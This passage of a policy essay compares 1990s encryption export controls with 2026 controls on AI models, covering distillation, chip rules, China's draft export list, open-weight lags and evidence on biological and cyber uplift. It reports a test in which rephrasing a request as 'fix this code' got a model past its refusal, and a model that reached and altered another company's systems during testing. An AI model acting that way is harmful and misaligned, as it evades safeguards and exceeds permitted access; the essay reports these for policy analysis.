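That comparison understates how practical distillation has become. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have queried its models on a large scale, and nobody reverse-engineers object code on anything like that scale. But a distilled model has its own weights, which its makers had to train, so even successful distillation doesn't give them the original model's technology. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it doesn't change the meaning of "release" in the existing rules.

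Rozenshtein describes another theory, which applies the controls to a model's answers instead of the model itself. The EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so if a model explained how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, that answer might be an export of technology. The theory works well for a dangerous answer but poorly for the June order, which named the models and did not distinguish requests for attack code from harmless requests. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

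The exclusion for published material is unlikely to help Anthropic, although the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Fable might qualify as widely disseminated software. People worldwide were using Fable but could not obtain or share a copy, so the model itself hardly seems published. An open-weight developer would have a much stronger claim to the exclusion.

The House of Representatives evidently doubted that existing law was enough. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. BIS had supported the bill, but it had not become law by mid-November and will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. The bill makes the theory behind the June order harder to defend, though a court would not treat it as proof that BIS lacked that power, because Congress sometimes passes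 laws to confirm what an agency can already do.

### Publication in 1996, a service in 2026

The 1996 encryption rules could treat posting encryption software on the internet as an export even if no foreigner downloaded it. The Diffusion Rule dropped that approach for model weights and let developers publish them freely. The June order extended the idea of an export in a different way, to cover foreigners' use of a model they could not download.

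This changes the best legal argument against the government. By 1996 the regulations named encryption software and defined when posting it counted as an export, so Bernstein's strongest objection was that the First Amendment did not allow such a rule. Anthropic's customers could first object that the regulations did not cover what the government was trying to stop. Congress could remove that objection with an ordinary law, unlike Bernstein's, which rested on the Constitution.

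An order also works better on a hosted model than on published software. Customs could not take PGP away from people abroad, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours. The speed of the withdrawal is good evidence that governments can control a hosted model, but it is not evidence either way about published weights.

Fable's return partly resembles export-grade encryption, because in both cases foreigners got an American product after its maker had restricted what it could do. But Anthropic can tighten or loosen the safeguards on its own servers at any time, while export-grade methods were still in other people's software in 2015.

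The newer procedure was less transparent than the 1996 encryption rules, which were vague but public. The June letter was secret at first, applied to one company and gave no general standard for deciding which model might be next. In its Diffusion Rule, Commerce had noted that the Export Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that improvised decisions like this make foreign governments doubt whether they can rely on American AI at all.

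### Chips and open weights since the order

The interim rule of November 2026 also controls remote access, in this case to chips. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The limit, roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power.

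That is a small number of chips for training the largest models. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 760 of them would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore also affects customers who train much smaller models or run existing ones. A Chinese company can freely download an American open-weight model but may find it harder to rent American chips abroad to run it.

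BIS has a better legal argument for this rule than it had in June, because chips are physical goods and the EAR have long regulated how buyers use controlled goods after export. The rule counts a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chips. But it also requires data centres already serving these customers to get a licence within 90 days, and WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. With this requirement, BIS comes close to licensing the service itself, a power it had asked Congress for.

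No comparable rule applies to open weights. In August 2026, Mark MacCarthy wrote in Tech Policy Press that the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded them. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against these restrictions, and MacCarthy thinks their campaign partly explains the exclusion.

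MacCarthy considers the exclusion illogical. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached and altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Publishing them would not make the model safer. He would ban models that fail a safety assessment, and enforce the ban through the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. The ban would not recover private copies, but it could keep a banned model out of most American businesses.

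Export controls are a poor tool against Chinese open models, because an American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it. The government would do better to start from Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign technology that adversaries could use to exploit weaknesses in American networks. The government would still have to decide what to do about copies that Americans already have.

The EAR exclude published material, which is an obstacle to stopping an American developer from posting its weights. BIS could add weights to the exceptions in section 734.7 and define posting them as an export, as it did for encryption in 1996. It might instead send a developer an "is informed" letter before release, while the weights are still secret and subject to the EAR. The developer could answer that the ordinary rules let owners publish their technology without permission, and that only the encryption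 rules expressly treated an internet posting as an export. But if it posted the weights before a court ruled, it would risk prosecution.

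## Whether others can make what is withheld

Even if BIS could lawfully stop an American developer from posting its weights, doing so would achieve little if someone abroad soon published an equally good model. In the 1990s a single programmer could write a substitute for an American encryption product. To match a leading AI model, a company has to train its own, which takes thousands of scarce chips, though copying another model's answers can save some of the work. In 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Since October the Chinese government has been preparing to require licenses for their export.

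### Coding a cipher and training a model

Eric Young put his free version of Netscape's SSL online within about three months. If he spent 30 hours a week on it, that comes to about 400 hours of one person's work.

Young's DES was also as strong as anyone else's. Every correct version of DES turns the same message and key into the same scrambled text, so an Israeli or Danish program had the same cipher as an American one, even if the rest of the product was worse. DES had not changed since 1977, so even a programmer who took years to copy it caught up completely.

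A rival that has an AI model's published architecture and training program still has nothing useful until it runs that program on an enormous amount of data. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both the American rule of 2025 and China's draft list, would take a single chip about 7,900 years if it performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100.

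10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours ÷ 20,000 chips ≈ 3,470 hours, or about 145 days

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, excluding staff, data, experiments and failed attempts. Rents vary with the chip, the contract and the market, and each additional dollar an hour would add $69 million.

A rival may not need a training run that large. ChinaTalk cites estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations, and that the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵. The last column below is for 760 chips. The American rule of November 2026 applies to overseas data centres with more than roughly that much computing power.

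| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 20,000 chips | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 14 million | $28 million | 29 days | about 2 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | $140 million | 145 days | about 10 years |

Many companies could pay $28 million, but getting 20,000 advanced chips into one place is harder, especially for a company in a country the United States won't sell them to.

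### Chips as a point of control

An official who wanted to deny Young the hardware he needed in 1995 would have had to stop him from buying a computer. A large AI training run, by contrast, needs thousands of advanced chips connected by fast links. Few companies can make such chips, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide.

The first effects of the November rule are uncertain. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which uses "SI" (superintelligence) to mean AI, relays a Reuters report of 26 November that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release that month. One source thought the new restrictions could delay the model until early 2027 or later. But the rule had been in force only a week, and some data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February to get permission to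 continue. Unless those data centres cut off their customers early, the rule probably explains little of the delay up to that point.

Moonshot may be more exposed. A person familiar with its operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. A one-year gap would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six, so Moonshot would fall about three months further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Losing all overseas computing is the worst case, since BIS says it will consider requests one by one.

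Chinese companies can also get chips made in China. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while other developers mix Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether these systems can run reliably through a long training job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the gap with American models will widen at first, but that the switch to domestic chips could leave the Chinese industry less vulnerable later. If he is right, the controls slow Chinese developers now but may lose some of their effect later.

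More efficient training methods also weaken chip controls, which limit how many chips a company can get but not what it can do with each one. If these methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a result that takes 20,000 chips and 145 days now would take 2,500 chips and the same time in three years. The leading companies would benefit from the same methods, so a rival restricted by the controls might stay just as far behind them, but it would still reach today's level. Chip controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to permanently preventing others from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

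### What distillation can replace

A company can get some of the benefit of another developer's training run by distilling the developer's model. The company sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

The computing required can be tiny. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting contained 2,000 tokens, the collection would come to 32 billion tokens. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, the usual estimate gives

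6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 4,300 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is less than $9,000. Companies may go through the data several times and add more expensive kinds of training, but even a hundred times this amount would be about 3 per cent of the largest Chinese run. No plausible limit on chips would prevent it.

But the company needs a capable model first. In comments to VOA, Chan distinguishes pretraining from post-training. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and uses most of the computing, and he expects limits on overseas chips to matter there. Distillation helps mainly with post-training, which improves the model on particular tasks, so he expects measures against it to slow updates between the major releases.

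AI companies dispute how much Chinese developers have relied on distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation attempts by several of them, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing products, and Moonshot has an obvious reason to deny the charge. None of these statements shows how good K3 would have been without answers from American models.

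In the encryption case, Young worked from public documents, so cutting him off from an American service would have made little difference. If Moonshot needed access to Fable, some of the foreign supply that supposedly makes American controls pointless depends on American companies, which could reduce it by policing their customers better. They can do much less about it if K3's improvement came from its architecture.

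### How far open models are behind

A foreign encryption product either used DES or didn't, but AI models vary in quality. Researchers therefore usually measure how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones since January. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months, or about 7 points. This small change doesn't by itself show that open models were falling further behind.

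The time lag can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures an open model's lag as the time since the release of the earliest closed model with at least the same score. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60, so someone choosing a model that month faced a 9-point gap.

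The lag also depends on the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test based on 60 photographs of people's attempts to assemble IKEA furniture.

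| Measurement in 2026 | Test | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Combined index | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |

The US government's estimates of six to eight months are at the high end of this range. The estimates may differ partly because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is on unfamiliar work.

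Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, shows why an overall score isn't enough to judge whether a model is dangerous. The British institute and its American counterpart tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open models, but was far behind the leading American models and could not carry out the hardest attacks. It suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That is plausible, since American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few good examples. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

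If gaps of this size last, withholding the weights of a leading American model keeps its abilities out of openly available models for about half a year. Software makers could use that time to fix flaws that the model finds. The delay would help much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for. Export controls on DES produced no comparable delay, because foreign versions were on sale while American companies were still applying for licences.

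### China's draft list of October 2026

All these measurements depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. According to the law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

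Meeting any one of the three thresholds (10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten) would bring a model's core technology under the licence requirement. Core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The parameter test matters most for now. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold, but ChinaTalk lists four with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The name of the Alibaba model indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion for each token. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Alibaba would have had to train it on

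10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 175 trillion tokens.

That is about ten times the amounts of training data in the earlier examples. A threshold that counts only operations would therefore miss most of the large models that Chinese companies build. A developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters, but that will become harder as models grow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters.

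The ranking test is the vaguest. The ranking can be based on overall performance, special abilities, number of requests, safety or training efficiency, and the draft names no organisation to do it. A cheap model that many people use could qualify without being among the most capable.

Separate entries in the draft would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". Among other exceptions, this licence requirement would not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of a model's training data and the model met conditions such as not reproducing that data. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

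In a set of questions and answers that a Chinese technology site reprinted as IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, the commerce ministry explained how it would treat different ways of taking a model abroad. These are its plans for a model that needs a licence:

| What the Chinese company does | Planned treatment |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign customers' requests through an API, app or website | Not controlled |
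| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | Not controlled |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| Shares technology already published | Not controlled |

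The Chinese draft puts weights on the list but not hosted services, which is almost the reverse of American practice since 2025. That makes sense if the aim is partly to protect trade secrets, since a hosted service brings in money without revealing how the model works. ChinaTalk reads the entry on frontier models mainly as a way to protect trade secrets, while the ministry stresses security and keeping AI under human control.

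The treatment of published weights resembles the American rules of January 2000, which let people post encryption source code if they sent the government a copy or its internet address. But publishers would still need a licence, and the ministry could stop granting it automatically. According to Shivam, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the *South China Morning Post* that it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. The easier procedure also applies only to technologies in the restricted group, so a company could not use it to publish something on the banned list.

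### Registration, and what companies have done since

Until the final list comes into force, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies, including exports that had already begun. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim system. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover publishing weights, since a developer who posts them signs no contract with the people who download them.

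An early report suggested that registration would do little to restrict exports. In late October, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their technology abroad (quoted in Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company had confirmed this when Reuters asked.

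Other companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing is consistent with the draft rules having caused these changes, but doesn't prove that they did. Alibaba can also earn more from a model that customers can only use through its own service, and Zhipu was already carrying out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

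The draft may have sped up some releases. Because the ministries plan to leave out technology that is already public, a company with a finished model has a reason to publish it before the list becomes final. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have announced a final version by early December.

### Foreign supply that depends on a government

The argument that controls are futile was stronger for encryption because nobody could cut off the foreign supply. By 1999, encryption products came from 35 countries, and anyone who lost access to one could find or write another. Open models near the frontier come mostly from a few Chinese companies, and the Chinese government can give orders to all of them.

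Developers who adapt published models still depend on the companies that release them, even when those models are widely downloaded. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, those developers could keep what they have, but most could not train a new model of the same size, so their models would gradually fall behind.

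China's proposal therefore weakens the claim that somebody abroad will always publish weights, but it does not yet show that anybody will stop. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source AI, and published weights have won Chinese companies users around the world. An American official who restricted open weights now, expecting China to do the same, would be relying on a draft under which permission would be nearly automatic.

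The proposal makes a joint limit easier to imagine than it was for encryption. The Wassenaar controls needed the agreement of 33 governments and still left large gaps, whereas Washington and Beijing together have authority over most of the companies that publish strong models. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) notes that the draft appeared while the two countries were setting up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. But each country would benefit if only the other held back, because its own companies would gain users, and neither has announced an agreement on open weights. A joint limit would also leave models that are already published, including K3, in circulation.

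The 2025 rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. If the United States revived that exemption, the Chinese government could keep closed American models under US export controls by refusing a licence for a stronger open model.

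## Who gains and who is endangered when code or weights are free

Delaying the release of code or weights by a few months is worthwhile only if they would do serious harm in that time. In the 1990s American officials predicted that free encryption would do such harm, and the US courts have since counted how often it defeats a wiretap. They found no cases for more than ten years, but by 2025 encryption was defeating more than a quarter of taps. The harm from model weights is harder to judge, because the same model can help both attackers and defenders and there is only limited evidence of how much it helps either.

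### What the FBI predicted

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, put the police's case to Congress several times. In 1995, according to the National Research Council, he warned that criminals' telephone calls would become indecipherable unless the government resolved the issue soon. In *Encryption*, a statement to a Senate committee, Freeh (1997) predicted that strong encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". The Office of the Attorney General repeated the prediction almost word for word in a letter on behalf of all American law enforcement.

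Freeh reported that encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-authorised intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Over three years, the computer cases in which agents met encryption or password protection had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 per cent of cases involving stored data. This second count mixes strong encryption with ordinary passwords, so it is weak evidence about either. He also described a terrorist who plotted to blow up 11 American airliners and kept encrypted files about the plot on his laptop. The encryption had not prevented police in Manila from arresting the man and seizing the laptop.

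The National Research Council's committee was less alarmed about telephone calls. As far as it could tell in 1996, encrypted calls had not yet caused the police significant trouble, because criminals mostly use what the public uses and the public had little encryption. It thought encrypted files were arguably the larger threat, because a person can encrypt a file alone but needs a partner with the same equipment to encrypt a call, and because the police seize records in far more cases than they tap telephones.

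Freeh told the senators that the export rules existed primarily for national security and foreign policy, and that the police worried more about encryption inside the United States, where it was legal. He wanted key recovery at home, and admitted that some criminals would use products without it. Wiretap counts can therefore test his prediction, but they can't measure what the intelligence agencies lost when the export controls ended.

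### Twenty-five years of wiretap counts

Congress required the courts to start counting encrypted wiretaps in 2000. For that year, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that officials had encountered encryption in 22 of 1,190 wiretaps and had read the messages in all 22. This is hard to reconcile with the 12 frustrated intercepts Freeh had reported for 1996. His figure may have included intelligence wiretaps, which the courts' reports exclude, or cases in which agents eventually got around the encryption.

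The Administrative Office's report for 2012 was the first to list wiretaps that investigators could not decipher, and it listed four. Anyone who had checked Freeh's prediction a year earlier would have concluded that he was wrong. The 2015 figures below come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), the 2020 figures from JD Supra's *Warranted Wiretapping*, and the rest from the courts' reports, including the one for 2024.

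| Year | Taps that met encryption | Taps officials could not read |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 22 | 0 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

JD Supra notes the growing use of messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Officials failed to read messages in 28 per cent of them, against about 0.3 per cent in 2015. Prosecutors sent in no data on 329 of the 2025 taps. If the encryption counts cover only the other 1,406, the share for that year is nearer 35 per cent.

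Even the wiretap counts may understate the problem. In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015), Amy Hess of the FBI says agents don't seek a wiretap if they expect the suspect to use an encrypted device. This would fit the fall in authorised taps from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025. However, the Administrative Office gives other reasons for the latest drop, including a backlog of drug cases that inflated the 2024 total. The counts also omit seized phones and computers, where the National Research Council had expected encryption to cause more trouble.

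But an investigation can succeed even if agents cannot read a tap, since they may still learn something from unencrypted calls, informants or seized records. The taps reported for 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of that year, 3 per cent more than the year before, although there were 24 per cent fewer taps. Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist quoted in Motherboard's *Data Shows Little Evidence for FBI's Concerns About Criminals Going Dark*, called an earlier year's counts "suggestive, but hardly conclusive". He found it more telling that officials could not name investigations that encryption had frustrated.

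Freeh was right that ordinary products would one day defeat many wiretaps. That took about twenty years, and there is no sign in the wiretap counts that it devastated policing. Keeping the export controls would have been a poor way to prevent it, because Americans were free to use strong encryption within the United States throughout.

### Hiding a message and finding a flaw

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A drug dealer who encrypts his messages keeps evidence from the police, but he doesn't make a bank's records easier to steal, and the bank can protect them with the same software. The main exception is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. They must still break into the victim's computer first, and encryption doesn't help them do that.

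An AI model has to find a flaw in a program before it can fix it, and an attacker can use the same discovery to break in. In the test behind the June order to Anthropic, as CEPA describes it, researchers took open-source code with known flaws, planted some more, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which was reportedly enough to get round its safeguards. Programmers make that request every day, and the wording is the same whether the person asking owns the code or plans to attack someone who uses it.

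The company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, but anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards its developer added.

Attack and defence are less evenly matched in biology than in software. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can distribute a vaccine against a new virus that quickly. The argument that defenders will have the same model as attackers is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

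### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm people would expect with it, minus the harm they would expect without it, given everything already available. In its simplest form,

marginal risk = (A₁ × p₁ − A₀ × p₀) × H

where A is the number of people who attempt some kind of attack, p is each one's chance of success, and H is the harm a success does. The subscript 1 means with the release and 0 means without it.

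Suppose that 100 people would attempt an attack with existing tools and 1 per cent would succeed, giving one expected success. If a new model raises the success rate to 1.4 per cent and leads another 20 people to try, the expected number is 120 × 0.014 = 1.68, so the release adds 0.68 expected successes. A laboratory can estimate the change in the success rate by giving some people the model and others only what they could already get, but it can't easily estimate how many more people will try. For hacking, an assessor should also subtract the attacks that defenders prevent with the new model.

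The result depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing a model with ordinary web searches measures what AI adds in general, while comparing it with the best open model measures what this release adds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had biology scores that looked worrying on their own, but the model added little to what other open models already offered. A developer looking for the worst case would also have to test a copy with the safeguards removed, since a malicious user could run that version.

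Comparing each model only with the latest open one can hide a growing danger. If ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by just 10 per cent, together they multiply the chance by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. An assessor would do better to compare each model with both the best one available today and a fixed baseline from some years back.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without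 safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions and received training only in safety. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

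| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The first difference is statistically meaningless. The second narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. The AI group also got further overall, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

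The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble spotting the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These results are mildly reassuring, but the trial was too small to settle much. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But a trained biologist might get more from the same models by recognising their errors.

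Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, and the history of wiretaps shows that a count can stay reassuring for a long time before it changes. The trial also compared AI with the internet, so it measured how much the models of 2025 collectively added to what the internet offers, not how much releasing the weights of one more model would add.

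### Hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models on multi-step simulated cyber-attacks. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of these simulations in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 7 to 65 per cent for Mythos Preview, so the results don't establish which model is better at completing the attack.

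Both are closed models. The institute found the leading open models some months behind on hacking, so publishing the weights of a model well ahead of them could give attackers abilities they would otherwise have to wait for.

A simulation has no comparison group like the biology trial's internet-only group, so it doesn't measure how much a particular attacker gains from the model. The model might add little for an expert who could have managed the attack without it, or for a beginner who wouldn't know how to use its help.

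### The open letter of June 2026

Security researchers objected within days to the order that cut off Fable and Mythos. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse it. By the Sunday evening, more than 40 people had signed, including Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). By 16 June, the letter had nearly 150 signatures (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

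The signers argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, and that the weakness Amazon's researchers had found in Fable also existed in other leading models. Stamos also feared that if a company could lose its product because the model was good at finding flaws, other American companies might stop building models that help defenders find them. At Anthropic's request, Moussouris had read the research paper behind the dispute, and concluded that the order harmed American cybersecurity.

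Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, supplies the best numbers for the defenders' case. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 271 bugs that the model found in the Firefox browser in a single release. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. Krikorian argues that openness has consistently favoured defenders because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better.

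But the maintainers had patched only 97 of those 1,596 flaws (about 6 per cent). Krikorian cautions that most of the flaws are not working exploits, and sees the shortage of people to fix them as a reason to give defenders more help. The same figures are also a reason to worry about attackers, because a model can find flaws much faster than volunteers can repair them, and an attacker with an equally good model could find many of the same ones.

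In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi disputes the idea that good people with a dangerous model can stop bad people who have the same one. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can do a great deal of damage before defenders finish patching. Defenders therefore need the better model first, and publishing weights can at most make the two sides equal. Thezvi adds that attackers used to be short of talent because most skilled people don't want to be criminals, and that AI makes this shortage matter less.

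A simple calculation shows how much a head start could be worth. Suppose a model can find 1,500 flaws and maintainers fix 10 a day. If attackers get the model at the same time as the maintainers, the flaws stay open for a total of

½ × 1,500 × 150 days = 112,500 flaw-days.

If maintainers start 90 days earlier, they have 600 flaws left when attackers get the model, and the total after that is

½ × 600 × 60 days = 18,000 flaw-days.

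The head start covers 60 per cent of the repair work but removes 84 per cent of the exposure. The calculation assumes that attackers find every flaw at once, which exaggerates the danger, and that users install every fix immediately, which understates it.

Old equipment is the hardest case. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an August 2026 open letter that other organisations also supported, says there is a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. It notes that operators can't patch some systems without disrupting essential services, and recommends other protections for those. It also asks governments and AI companies to give hospitals, water utilities and similar organisations capable models and practical help. OpenAI sells such models, but its point about old systems is sound, because a head start doesn't help a machine that nobody updates.

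The signers of the researchers' letter and their critics disagree less about weights than they seem to. The signers wanted the government to restore access to hosted models, one of which, Fable, had safeguards. Mozilla made its 271 fixes using early access that Anthropic controlled, the kind of advantage thezvi wants defenders to have. Neither the letter nor the fixes are evidence for publishing the weights of a model like Mythos as soon as it is finished. Defenders who can't get approved access, or can't send confidential code to another company's servers, have a better reason to want open weights.

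### What a wrong decision costs

If officials wrongly restrict something useful, much of the harm falls on the people who would have used it to protect themselves. Export-grade encryption left foreign customers with weak browsers and was still endangering websites in 2015. An unnecessary restriction on weights would leave flaws unfixed and make private users more dependent on companies that can read their requests. Lifting the restriction later would not undo an attack that a better-equipped defender would have stopped.

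The harm from wrongly allowing a release depends on what people can do with it. With encryption, police lost access to particular conversations, including those on 486 wiretaps in 2025, but could still investigate the suspects in other ways. A model that gives attackers a sudden advantage could do its damage all at once. Much of the danger from hacking should shrink with time, because software makers would eventually repair the flaws the model found. But a model that substantially helped someone start an epidemic could cause a great many deaths, which no later correction could undo, and nobody could recall its weights.

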